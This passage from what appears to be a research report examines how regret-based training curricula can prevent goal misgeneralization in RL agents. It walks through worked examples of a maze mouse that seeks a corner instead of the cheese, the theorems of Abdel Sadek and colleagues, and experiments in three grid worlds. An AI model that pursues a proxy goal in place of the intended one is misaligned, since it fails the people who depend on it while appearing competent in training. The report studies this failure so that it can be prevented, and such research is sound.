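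Σ y(i) s(i) + α H(y),

where s(i) is the agent's regret on level i, and H(y) is the entropy of the list, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. The weight α determines how much the adversary gains by spreading its choices. The entropy term keeps it from putting all the probability on one level, and it also ensures that the adversary has a single best response to each policy. The adversary learns much faster than the agent, so it can stay close to that response as the policy changes.

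Under these conditions, training finds a policy that small changes can barely improve against the adversary's best response. This guarantee is only local, so a corner-seeking policy might qualify if small changes to the network hardly affect its chance of reaching the cheese. The proof also assumes that the policy gives every action at least some minimum probability. It covers regret but not learnability, because an agent that maximizes its return doesn't necessarily reduce learnability. For example, learnability rises when the agent's success rate goes from 10% to 50%.

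NCC, the practical version of the algorithm, departs from several of these assumptions. It uses PPO and usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones. In MiniGrid, where the researchers could calculate true regret, NCC with regret was by far the most robust method on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where they couldn't calculate it, NCC clearly beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. This fits Rutherford and colleagues' finding that regret works well when researchers can measure it.

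Learnability applies only to levels that end in either success or failure. For other games, Monette and colleagues score a level by multiplying the spread of the agent's returns on it by a weight. The weight is highest when the level's average return is close to the buffer's overall average. With this score, NCC beat the best earlier curriculum in Craftax, a survival game.

### Later attempts to estimate regret

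Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) try to repair the estimates in *TRACED*. They break regret into three parts and argue that positive value loss captures only the critic's error. They add a second term for a learned model's error in predicting the agent's next observation. Their method also favours levels that seem to make other levels easier. In MiniGrid, agents trained with it solved 22% more test mazes than agents trained with ACCEL for the same number of updates, and training took 6% more computing time.

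Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that a level can score high on positive value loss or MaxMC only if something goes well for the agent. On the hardest levels, the agent usually does worse than the critic expects. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), is high when the agent goes on to achieve much less than the highest value the critic assigned along its path.

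Mead and colleagues tested MNA in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Random generation rarely produces such mazes. SFL did poorly, and PLR did very poorly with either of the older scores but much better with MNA. The researchers' own level generator did better still, but training took about four times as long.

MNA can give an impossible maze a high score if the critic overestimates the maze's value. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on every level that the agent has never solved.

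### A worked example: the mouse in the empty corner

None of these studies tested the scores on an agent with a wrong goal. The figures below were calculated for this report. They use the same settings as the earlier comparison of scores, but add learnability and other mazes. The mouse always walks ten steps to an empty corner, where the episode ends, so its true regret is again 0.99.

Suppose first that the critic predicts 0.99 throughout, as if the cheese were in the corner. The only large error comes at the last step, where δ = 0 − 0.99 = −0.99. The advantage estimate k steps earlier is about −0.99 × 0.949^k. The L1 value loss is the average size of these estimates, which is 0.79 over ten steps. Positive value loss is zero because every estimate is negative, and MaxMC is −0.99.

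As before, all three scores are zero once the critic has learned to predict 0. Learnability is zero in both cases because p = 0. The table adds other mazes for comparison, with value losses averaged over many attempts.

| What happens | True regret | L1 value loss | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse always goes to the corner, and the critic expects cheese there | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 |
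| The mouse always goes to the corner, and the critic expects nothing | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls seal off the cheese, and the critic expects nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mouse finds the cheese by chance in 1% of attempts and has already done so once | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| The mouse finds the cheese half the time | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The L1 value loss of 0.79 could be much lower in practice. If the mouse stays in the corner until step 128 and the critic predicts zero return after it arrives, the same errors average 0.06. MNA would be about 0.8 in the ten-step episode, but its rule for unsolved levels sets the score to zero.

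The second and third rows are identical except for the true regret, so no score based only on rewards and the critic's predictions can distinguish the two mazes. A curriculum would need other information, such as the shortest path to the cheese or a second agent that finds it.

This information can also come from chance, because a policy trained with PPO chooses its actions partly at random and the mouse will sometimes stray from its usual route. If it finds the cheese in 1% of attempts, a single success raises MaxMC to 0.98, twice the score of the half-solved maze. Learnability rises only to 0.01, so SFL would rank almost any half-solved maze higher. SFL's usual search of 2,000 steps per level could also miss the success, since it allows about 15 full-length attempts and there is an 86% chance that all of them fail.

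Such successes are most likely early in training, when the mouse still moves almost at random, or when the cheese is near its route. They become rarer as the mouse gets better at reaching the corner. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that one regret estimator selected distinguishing levels no more often than random sampling did.

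## 2025: When minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization

None of the scores that curricula use can reliably detect a mouse that always walks to an empty corner. In a paper for the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out mathematically what training would guarantee if a curriculum could calculate regret exactly and find the worst levels for any policy. They compare minimax expected regret, the objective behind PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL, with maximum expected value, the objective behind domain randomization, which seeks the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Their main results assume a finite set of levels and a policy that observes the whole level.

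### Levels that separate two goals

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example. Training on such a level never penalizes a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

A level θ is C-distinguishing if some policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C:

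max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ) > C.

The word "some" matters, for example, when walls seal off the corner but not the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies do equally well on the proxy goal, whether the mouse fetches the cheese or stands still. The maze is distinguishing because a mouse that stands still misses the cheese. Training there penalizes that mouse but not one that fetches the cheese.

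If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger C, a level can be neither. For example, if every proxy-optimal policy reached the true goal but arrived 100 steps late, each would lose at most about 0.1, which is more than 0 but less than 0.8. This can't happen in the cheese mazes. Whenever the cheese is reachable and outside the corner, a proxy-optimal mouse can miss it completely and lose at least 0.88. Every such maze is therefore C-distinguishing for C = 0.8.

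Goal misgeneralization becomes a danger when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

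The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or which levels distinguish it from the intended goal. But the training method must have access to such levels, and the reward must be correct on them. Either condition may fail outside small mazes.

### Why a good average permits the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theory allows a tolerance ε. Under maximum expected value, a policy is acceptable if its average true return on the training levels is at most ε below the highest possible average. Returns range from 0 to 1.

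Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, while its true return there is more than βC below the best. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. On each C-distinguishing level, choose a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than C of the true return. By definition, one exists. On every other level, choose any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal. The policy observes the level, so a single policy can combine all these behaviours.
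2. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.
3. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

The policy is as good as possible at the proxy goal on every level, so its failure isn't due to a lack of skill.

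For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.95 and C = 0.8. Of 10,000 training mazes, 100 have reachable cheese outside the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there loses at most 1 in each of those 100 mazes, or at most 0.01 on average over all 10,000, so it is acceptable. In deployment, the cheese is outside the corner in 9,500 of every 10,000 mazes. The mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of these, so its average loss is more than 0.76.

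Theorem 1 shows only that training could produce this mouse, not that it is likely to. A mouse that always fetches the cheese is also acceptable. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study such a bias. They analyse an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's parameters and updates these probabilities with experience. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the group of similar policies with the lowest value of

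nG + λ log n,

where n is the number of episodes, G is the policies' average regret and λ is a measure of their complexity. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so simple policies with some regret can win early on and then lose to more complex policies with less regret.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 10 for going to the corner and 30 for fetching the cheese. If going to the corner has an average regret of 0.01, the learner switches to fetching the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If the regret is only 0.001, because mazes that distinguish the two goals are rarer, the switch takes about 250,000 episodes.

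Elliott and colleagues found similar stages when they trained a network in a small grid world. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while estimated complexity rose. An agent can therefore go through a corner-seeking stage even when most levels are distinguishing, and might remain in that stage if training ended too soon. But these results come from an idealized learner and one small environment, so we can't infer from them how likely a wrong goal is elsewhere.

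### Why a low worst-case regret does not

Under minimax expected regret, an adversary responds to each policy with the level distribution on which that policy's expected regret is highest. A policy is acceptable if this maximum is within ε of the lowest maximum that any policy can achieve. The adversary can put all the probability on the policy's worst level, so an acceptable policy must meet this standard on every level.

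Theorem 2 states that every acceptable policy has a true return in deployment within ε of the best possible. The proof has four steps:

1. The lowest possible maximum regret is zero. The policy observes the level, so one policy can use the best behaviour for each level and have no regret anywhere.
2. An acceptable policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level distribution.
3. The deployment distribution is one of the distributions available to the adversary, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.
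4. Regret measures the shortfall from the best behaviour on each level. Since one policy can have the best behaviour on all levels, this is also the shortfall from the best single policy in deployment.

The first step requires a single policy that is optimal on every level. Having a separate optimal policy for each level wouldn't be enough, because those policies might conflict, as they do in the two identical-looking T-mazes.

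The table applies both standards to the corner-seeking mouse from the example.

| Level distribution | Share of distinguishing levels | The mouse's average loss | Within the tolerance of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% | At most 0.01 | Yes |
| Deployment | 95% | More than 0.76 | No |
| Chosen by the adversary | 100% | More than 0.8 | No |

The mouse passes the maximum expected value test, which uses only the training distribution, but fails the minimax regret test because it loses more than 40 times the tolerance, ε, on the adversary's distribution. With ε = 0.02, any policy that passes the minimax regret test loses at most 0.02 in deployment. This bound is useful only if ε is small, since an ε of 0.9 would allow a loss of 0.9.

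The proof of Theorem 2 doesn't use the proxy goal, α, β or C. This is a strength, because the guarantee covers every proxy, including those the designer hasn't thought of. But it also means that the theorem rules out goal misgeneralization only by ruling out every large loss of reward, whether the mouse goes to the wrong place or gets stuck against a wall.

The guarantee also covers only shifts within the set of levels available to the adversary. If the cheese is in the corner in every available maze, the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret. Deployment could include mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) studies a similar guarantee for models trained on data, with regret bounds that have to hold for every test distribution in a family of reweightings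 of the training distribution. Reweighting can make rare examples common but can't add kinds of examples that never occur in training.

### The converse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy must meet the minimax-regret standard to be robust to every possible shift. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible on every level distribution, its regret is at most ε even on the worst one. Regret can't be negative, so the policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, and it meets the standard.

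The converse applies to a policy however it was trained. Domain randomization could also find a policy that is robust to every shift, although its objective doesn't require this. A designer who expects one particular deployment may not need robustness to every shift. For example, a mouse that misses the cheese only in the lower right corner fails the minimax-regret standard, but it works well if the cheese is never there in deployment.

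### Imperfect adversaries and hidden information

Theorem 2 assumes that the adversary always finds the highest regret. Suppose instead that, for every policy, it finds a distribution on which the policy's regret is within η of the highest. If the agent comes within ε of the lowest regret it can achieve against this adversary, its deployment return is within ε + η of the best. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1, for example, its return is at most 0.12 below the best.

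A similar bound holds if training ends in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The adversary then has to come close to the maximum only for the agent's final policy.

This result gives no useful guarantee if the adversary can't find any distinguishing levels. If it can produce only mazes with the cheese in the corner, it finds a regret of 0 for the corner-seeking mouse, when the true maximum is about 1. So η is also about 1, and the bound allows the mouse to lose all the available reward. The guarantee weakens gradually only if the adversary's errors are small for every policy, including policies with the wrong goal.

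Hidden information weakens the guarantee in a different way, because it can make some regret irreducible. For these cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an acceptable policy's deployment return is within ε + g of the best, where

g = (lowest achievable maximum regret) − (lowest achievable regret in deployment).

In the earlier training set that combined cheese mazes with two T-mazes, the lowest achievable maximum regret is about 2. If deployment contains only cheese mazes that the mouse can see completely, the lowest achievable regret is 0. The gap g is then about 2, which is more than the mouse could lose, so the guarantee is useless. If deployment instead contains only the two T-mazes in equal numbers, g is 0 and the agent is within ε of the best possible policy, although it still takes the wrong turn about half the time.

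This gap is the theoretical counterpart of regret stagnation, and a refinement like the one by Beukman and colleagues can address it. The proof works for any restricted set of policies, so it also covers a mouse that sees the whole maze but has a network too small to learn the best behaviour everywhere.

### Why maximizing the worst-case return fails

The maximin rule, which maximizes the worst-case return, is simpler to apply than minimax regret because it doesn't require knowing the best possible return. The corner-seeking mouse earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so maximin might seem to rule out this behavior too.

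Maximizing worst-case return doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization if some mazes have sealed-off cheese, because every policy then has a worst-case return of 0. A mouse that heads for the corner therefore does as well by this standard as one that always fetches reachable cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. Let v be the highest return that any policy can earn on the least rewarding levels. A policy that earns at least v on every level maximizes the worst-case return, even if it could earn much more on most levels. If v is 0.3, such a policy can earn only 0.3 on a level where the best return is 1, provided some behaviour earns exactly 0.3 there. If v is 0, the policy may earn 0 on every level.

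This result alone shows that a low return is possible, but not that the policy pursues the proxy goal. When the cheese is sealed off, however, every policy is acceptable, including the one that always goes to the corner.

In the cheese mazes, the problem comes entirely from unsolvable levels. If the designer removed every maze that the mouse can't solve within 128 steps, v would be at least 0.88. An acceptable mouse would then have to reach the cheese in at least 88% of attempts in every maze, which rules out always going to the corner. Minimax regret doesn't require this filter.

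### The same tolerance is harder to reach

The two theorems apply the same tolerance ε to different objectives, so comparing them directly makes minimax regret look better than it should. The argument and calculations that follow are this report's own. Abdel Sadek and colleagues introduce the tolerance because training has limited optimization power, but the same amount of training can bring an agent much closer to optimal on one objective than on the other.

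With a tolerance of 0.02 on average return, the mouse can fail completely in 2% of the training mazes, whereas the same tolerance on worst-case regret requires it to reach the cheese in roughly 98% of attempts in every solvable maze. A 13 by 13 grid in which each square can be wall or floor has about 7 × 10^50 possible layouts. If a mouse with the right goal always gets stuck in just one solvable maze, its maximum regret is at least 0.88, so it fails the minimax-regret standard and Theorem 2 guarantees almost nothing about how it will do in deployment.

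Worst-case regret is also much harder to check than average return, which a designer can estimate well from a few thousand random mazes. If the mouse fails in one maze in a million, a test on 10,000 random mazes has a 99% chance of missing the failure. In practice, a designer could rarely confirm that a trained agent meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

A stricter tolerance on the average return can also rule out the wrong goal. The corner-seeking mouse in the example loses more than αC = 0.008 in training, so a tolerance of 0.008 would exclude it. But to limit the average loss on the distinguishing training mazes to 0.02, the tolerance would have to be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, a hundred times stricter than the original. It would have to be stricter still to limit the loss in a deployment that concentrates on the rarest of those mazes.

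*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves a related result for reward functions learned from data. If the average error is low enough, the worst-case regret is also low. But for any fixed average error, some data distributions still allow large regret.

A fairer comparison would give both objectives the same amount of training. In the example, random sampling uses distinguishing mazes in 1% of episodes. An adversary that selected only distinguishing mazes would give the mouse 100 times as much practice on them. This could make the right goal easier to learn even if the mouse never came close to the minimax-regret standard. We can't tell from the theorems whether it does, because they describe which policies are acceptable, not how training reaches them.

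## 2025: Tests of regret-based curricula in three maze environments

The theorems describe ideal training, in which an adversary always finds the worst levels and the agent responds almost perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small maze environments to find out how close existing curricula come to this ideal. They varied how often the true goal and a proxy goal required different behavior in the training levels, then tested the agents on levels where the two goals usually did.

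### Three grid worlds modelled on Procgen

The environments imitate the altered Procgen games in which Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote the new environments from scratch in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, which made it easier to build custom level generators and analyse the results.

All three environments use a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The generator puts a wall on each square with 25% probability, so the levels look like scattered blocks, unlike Procgen's corridors. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent receives a stack of yes-or-no grids, called channels, instead of a colour image. For example, one channel marks the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese. Together, the channels show everything about the level.

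Cheese in the Corner adapts Maze I. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. The cheese is in that corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing ones.

In Cheese on a Dish, which adapts Maze II, the proxy is an object instead of a place. Touching the cheese or the dish ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward. The cheese lies on the dish in non-distinguishing levels and is placed independently of it in distinguishing levels. The researchers marked the dish in six identical channels and the cheese in one, which makes the dish slightly easier to learn.

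Keys and Chests has the same rules as the earlier game, with a reward of 1 per chest. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most 3 chests in either kind of level, so returns are easier to compare than in the Procgen version.

These labels are only approximately correct. Walls seal off the cheese in about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and about 7% of the distinguishing ones, because a corner is easier to block than a square in the interior. In Keys and Chests, even an agent with the right goal may collect several keys at once if this saves time later, so the two goals differ mainly in how long a detour they justify.

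The cheese has its own channel, so the agent doesn't have to learn what cheese looks like. This weakens the objection to the CoinRun results that the agent might have been unable to recognize a coin away from the wall. But it makes the task easier than one in which the agent has to pick out objects from an image.

No one seems to have published a test of regret-based curricula on the altered Procgen games themselves. *jaxgmg*, a library that includes environments with the same three names, lists Procgen-style mazes and a CoinRun-like platform game only as possible additions. Speed may be one reason to prefer simpler environments. On a laptop, the library runs about 3.2 million steps of Cheese in the Corner per second with grids of yes-or-no values, and about 50,000 with colour images.

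### Mixing ordinary levels with rare exceptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built one generator for non-distinguishing levels and another for distinguishing levels in each environment. In each training distribution, a share α of the levels came from the distinguishing-level generator. They varied α from 0.00001 (one level in 100,000) to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison.

The researchers compared domain randomization with two curricula, robust PLR and ACCEL. All three methods used PPO with the same network, and the agent learned from the same number of steps under each, 200 million in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They repeated every run with eight random seeds in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests.

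At the lowest α, an agent would see very few levels from the distinguishing generator. Each round of training used 256 parallel games of 128 steps. If every game in a round had its own level, 200 million steps would cover about 1.6 million levels, about 16 of them from that generator. Robust PLR scored two batches of new levels for every batch it trained on, so it would sample about 31 such levels. ACCEL drew as many new levels as domain randomization, but it also scored an edited version of every level it replayed.

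This extra play roughly doubled the training time. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, a run in either cheese environment took about 40 minutes with domain randomization and 80 with a curriculum. In Keys and Chests, the times were 60 and 110 minutes.

Both curricula kept 4,096 levels in the buffer and used the original PLR settings of 0.1 for the temperature and the staleness weight. ACCEL made 12 small edits to each level it replayed. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting square. In Keys and Chests, they could also move keys and chests. They never moved the cheese or the dish, or changed the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL could make variations of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

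After training, the researchers measured each agent's average return on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Some of these levels were unsolvable, so the average return of agents trained with α = 1 is a better estimate of the highest achievable average than a perfect score.

### Two ways to estimate regret

The researchers ran each curriculum with two regret estimators. The max-latest estimator needs no special knowledge of the environment:

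Ĝ(π; θ) = V̂_max(θ) − V̂_latest(π; θ).

V̂_max(θ) is the highest return the agent has achieved on level θ, and V̂_latest(π; θ) is the current policy's average return from its latest play of that level. This estimator resembles MaxMC but uses measured returns instead of the critic's predictions.

The oracle-latest estimator replaces the agent's record with the best possible return:

Ĝ(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V̂_latest(π; θ).

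In the cheese environments, the best return follows from the length of the shortest path.

Keys and Chests requires more work because the mouse has to choose the order in which it visits keys and chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ways to pick three chests in order, and 5 ways to interleave the keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The program calculates the return for all 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 combinations and keeps the highest. The count is the same with 10 keys and 3 chests.

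The first term of this estimate is exact, but the current policy's return is estimated from a small sample of play. The oracle calculates how much true reward was available, so it doesn't need any information about the agent's proxy goal.

The table applies both estimators to the mouse from the earlier examples, with the cheese ten steps away.

| What happens | True regret | Max-latest | Oracle-latest |
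|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse goes to an empty corner and has never found the cheese | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| The mouse goes to an empty corner but once found the cheese by accident | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Walls seal off the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, max-latest avoids the negative score that MaxMC can give, but it still scores the maze 0, the same as an unsolvable maze. Only the oracle distinguishes between them. Neither estimator gives unsolvable mazes a high score, and the curricula quickly removed these mazes from their buffers.

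### How rare the exceptions could be

With domain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2%, the smallest nonzero share they tested, was enough in CoinRun. The share needed differs between environments, so the CoinRun figure isn't a safe rule for other games.

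The curricula generally worked even with rarer exceptions. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods learned the right goal with either estimator when exceptions had a 1% share, and some versions did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust, preventing goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every positive share tested, even one in 100,000. Robust PLR with max-latest was the weakest curriculum overall, though not in Keys and Chests.

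The researchers also recorded how often each curriculum selected distinguishing levels. The curricula selected them more often than random sampling would, except with max-latest in Keys and Chests. This supports the explanation that replaying distinguishing levels corrected the agent's goal, although the experiments didn't separate this from other effects of a curriculum.

About 16 levels out of 1.6 million could be enough for ACCEL because it can multiply them until they make up a large share of its buffer. With the oracle, a maze in which the mouse ignores reachable cheese scores close to 1 and ranks near the top. When ACCEL replays the maze, it also makes a copy with slightly different walls or a different starting square. If the mouse misses the cheese there too, the copy also enters the buffer and produces further copies.

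In all these copies, the cheese stays where the generator first put it, so 16 original levels can contain at most 16 cheese positions, out of 168 squares outside the corner. Since the agents still did well on average with cheese in random places, they must have learned something more general than a list of positions.

The guarantee in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on α, but real curricula need a generator or editor to supply the levels. As α fell, the curricula selected fewer distinguishing levels, and below some value of α each method's agents learned the proxy. For ACCEL with the oracle, that value was between 0 and 0.00001.

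### Why estimated regret backfired in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomization, although ACCEL with the oracle did very well. The two versions differed only in how they estimated the best return, so bad estimates must have caused the failure.

Max-latest can detect a missed opportunity only if the agent has taken it at least once. A distinguishing level has only three chests and ten keys, and the mouse needs both a key and a free path to each chest, so it is unlikely to open all three quickly by chance. A lucky episode is much more likely in an ordinary level, which has ten chests.

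Suppose that in a distinguishing level the mouse spends most of its time collecting keys and has never opened more than one chest. If it opens one again, max-latest is about 0, although the true regret is close to 2. In an ordinary level, the mouse usually opens two chests but once opened three, so max-latest is about 1, close to the true regret. A curriculum using this estimate would choose the ordinary level, even though the mouse has less to gain there.

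ACCEL suffered from this more than robust PLR did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that its greater flexibility became a disadvantage. Presumably it kept copying ordinary levels with high regret estimates, and the copies took up buffer space that distinguishing levels would otherwise have had. Robust PLR can't make copies, so its buffer depends more directly on what the generator supplies.

The researchers suggest improving the estimate by either training a separate agent to find the best return, much as PAIRED uses an antagonist, or including a critic's predictions. Both methods could reproduce the original problem. The separate agent might also collect too many keys, and a critic that has only seen poor results may predict that nothing better is possible.

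### Checking that the agents had learned the wrong goal

A low return on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent lacked skill. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues first tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels. In the two cheese environments, every method achieved high returns on these levels at every value of α.

The researchers then calculated the return the agents would have received on distinguishing levels if the proxy goal had been rewarded. This proxy return was high when the true return was low. Agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish, so they were still capable of pursuing a goal.

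Keys and Chests has no equally clear proxy reward, so the researchers counted the keys in the mouse's inventory. A distinguishing level has at most three chests, so any keys beyond the third are useless. The trend was again consistent with goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't show why the agent collected the extra keys, as in the Procgen version.

One group of agents, trained in Keys and Chests by domain randomization with α = 1, had never seen an ordinary level with few keys and many chests, and earned lower returns on such levels. A curriculum that replayed only exceptional levels might therefore create a new weakness on the most common ones. In practice, a level's regret rises when the agent begins to fail there, which should return the level to the buffer if the regret estimate works.

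The averages on distinguishing levels also don't show how results varied with the cheese's position. To examine this, the researchers created 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. They tested one trained agent from each combination of method and α.

When exceptions were rare and methods were simpler, agents found the cheese in only part of the maze. More exceptions and more advanced methods extended this area, but some agents still had blind spots, cheese positions where they did badly despite doing well elsewhere. An agent that always misses reachable cheese in one position fails the minimax-regret standard, no matter how good its average performance is.

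### What the editor is allowed to change

ACCEL's results depend on what its edits can change. In further experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the original edit rule with three others. The table describes them for Cheese in the Corner. Every rule makes 12 edits.

| Edit rule | Can an edit move the cheese? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, used in the main tests | No | More robust than constant or binomial |
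| Constant | The last edit moves it to a random square with probability α and otherwise to the corner | Less robust than identity |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of moving it as in the constant rule | Between constant and identity |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always moves it to a random square | Finds distinguishing levels even when α = 0 |

The constant rule makes it hard for ACCEL to build on the rare mazes it finds with the cheese outside the corner. With α = 0.01, 99% of the edited versions of such a maze would have the cheese back in the corner. Under the binomial rule, about 35% of edited levels keep the cheese where it was, because none of the 12 edits moves it. This probably explains why the binomial rule did better than the constant rule.

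When α is 0, the first three rules can never produce a maze with the cheese outside the corner, so ACCEL has no such maze to select, however well it estimates regret. Under the unrestricted rule, the editor can produce these mazes even though the generator never does. ACCEL then filled the buffer with distinguishing levels using either estimator.

This is the strongest result in one sense, because ordinary training levels contained no evidence against the proxy. But the editor put the cheese in random places, much like the generator for the test levels, so a designer with such an editor could have trained on random cheese positions from the start. The unrestricted rule would be more useful if an editor could vary hundreds of features and the designer didn't know which of them mattered. The experiments don't test that case, since the one feature that mattered changed in every edited level.

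### More training, nearby cheese and a conspicuous dish

Longer training gives agents trained with domain randomization more chances to encounter rare exceptions. The researchers tested this in Cheese on a Dish by extending training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. At α = 0.001, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower values of α, more training helped less and less, and the agents remained less robust than most curriculum-trained agents were after 200 million steps.

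The curricula compare favourably even after allowing for their extra play. At the speed of the main experiments, 1,500 million steps of domain randomization would take about five hours, compared with 80 minutes for a curriculum run.

Domain randomization might still be able to learn the right goal from rarer distinguishing levels. By the same count as before, 1.5 billion steps at α = 0.0001 would include about 1,200 of these levels. The standard run at α = 0.001 included about 1,600, and that wasn't enough either. To include as many at α = 0.00001 as a standard run does at α = 0.01, domain randomization would need about 200 billion steps, or four weeks on the same GPU. Even then, the agent might not learn as much from them because of the long gaps between them.

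In another experiment, the researchers restricted the cheese in the distinguishing levels of Cheese in the Corner to a square region around the top left corner and varied the region's size. They then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. The curricula used max-latest, and α ranged from 0.0003 to 0.01.

Domain randomization did badly with every region. It also needed about 10% distinguishing levels when the cheese could be anywhere, so these results show little about the effect of the regions. The curricula selected the restricted levels more often than random sampling would, and in some cases this was enough to produce agents that found cheese outside the region. Theorem 2 doesn't cover such cases, so success there depends on how the agent generalizes. Most settings had only one training run, so the evidence is weak.

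In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers varied how prominent the dish was by marking it in between 1 and 24 channels. With one channel, all the methods were fairly robust even at small values of α. Additional channels added no information about the maze, but they made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish.

The curricula were affected far less, and they selected distinguishing levels about equally often regardless of how many channels marked the dish. A more prominent dish might make the proxy easier to learn, but an agent that follows it still misses the cheese and has high regret. The experiment also shows that the 1% threshold for domain randomization in this environment depends on the number of channels, which is an arbitrary choice.

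### Adversaries that minimize return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested whether a curriculum could prioritize levels by low return instead of high regret. They changed only the scoring in robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL, giving each level a score of −V̂_latest(π; θ) so that the levels with the lowest returns scored highest. This scoring rule is the practical counterpart of the maximin rule.

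The resulting agents did badly on distinguishing levels in both environments tested, Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. They also did badly on ordinary levels, so the main problem was a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the buffer at most values of α. Only about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator were unsolvable, so the adversaries had selected for them. The share of unsolvable mazes fell as distinguishing levels became more common, but not below about half.

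Removing the unsolvable mazes might not have fixed the training. The buffers quickly filled with levels where the agent's estimated return was zero, including some that a better agent could have solved. The researchers think training failed mainly because the agent never received a reward on these levels and so had nothing to learn from.

### What a practitioner can take from the oracle results

In the oracle experiments, changing only the regret estimate took ACCEL from worse than domain randomization to the best method in Keys and Chests. A practitioner whose curriculum fails in a similar way should therefore check the regret estimates before giving up on regret as an objective.

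But current methods are unlikely to match the oracle's performance in other environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that exact regret is out of reach in complex environments, and Mead and colleagues add that the weaknesses of existing estimates get worse as the environment grows. The max-latest results are a better guide to what a method can do without a solver, and they ranged from good in Cheese in the Corner to harmful in Keys and Chests.

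Using an exact solver to train an agent is also somewhat circular. The algorithm that finds the shortest path to the cheese could steer the mouse directly or supply correct routes for it to imitate, so anyone who has it may not need reinforcement learning for the task. Solving levels is also much slower than generating them. On a laptop, *jaxgmg* can generate almost a million block mazes of this size per second but solve only about 1,350.

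Estimating regret may take much less than a full solver in some tasks. In the cheese mazes, even the slowest success earns 0.88, so the best return in any solvable maze is between 0.88 and 1. The generator could guarantee that a maze is solvable by laying down an open path before adding walls. The curriculum could then score each level as 1 minus the agent's current average return, without calculating the shortest route.

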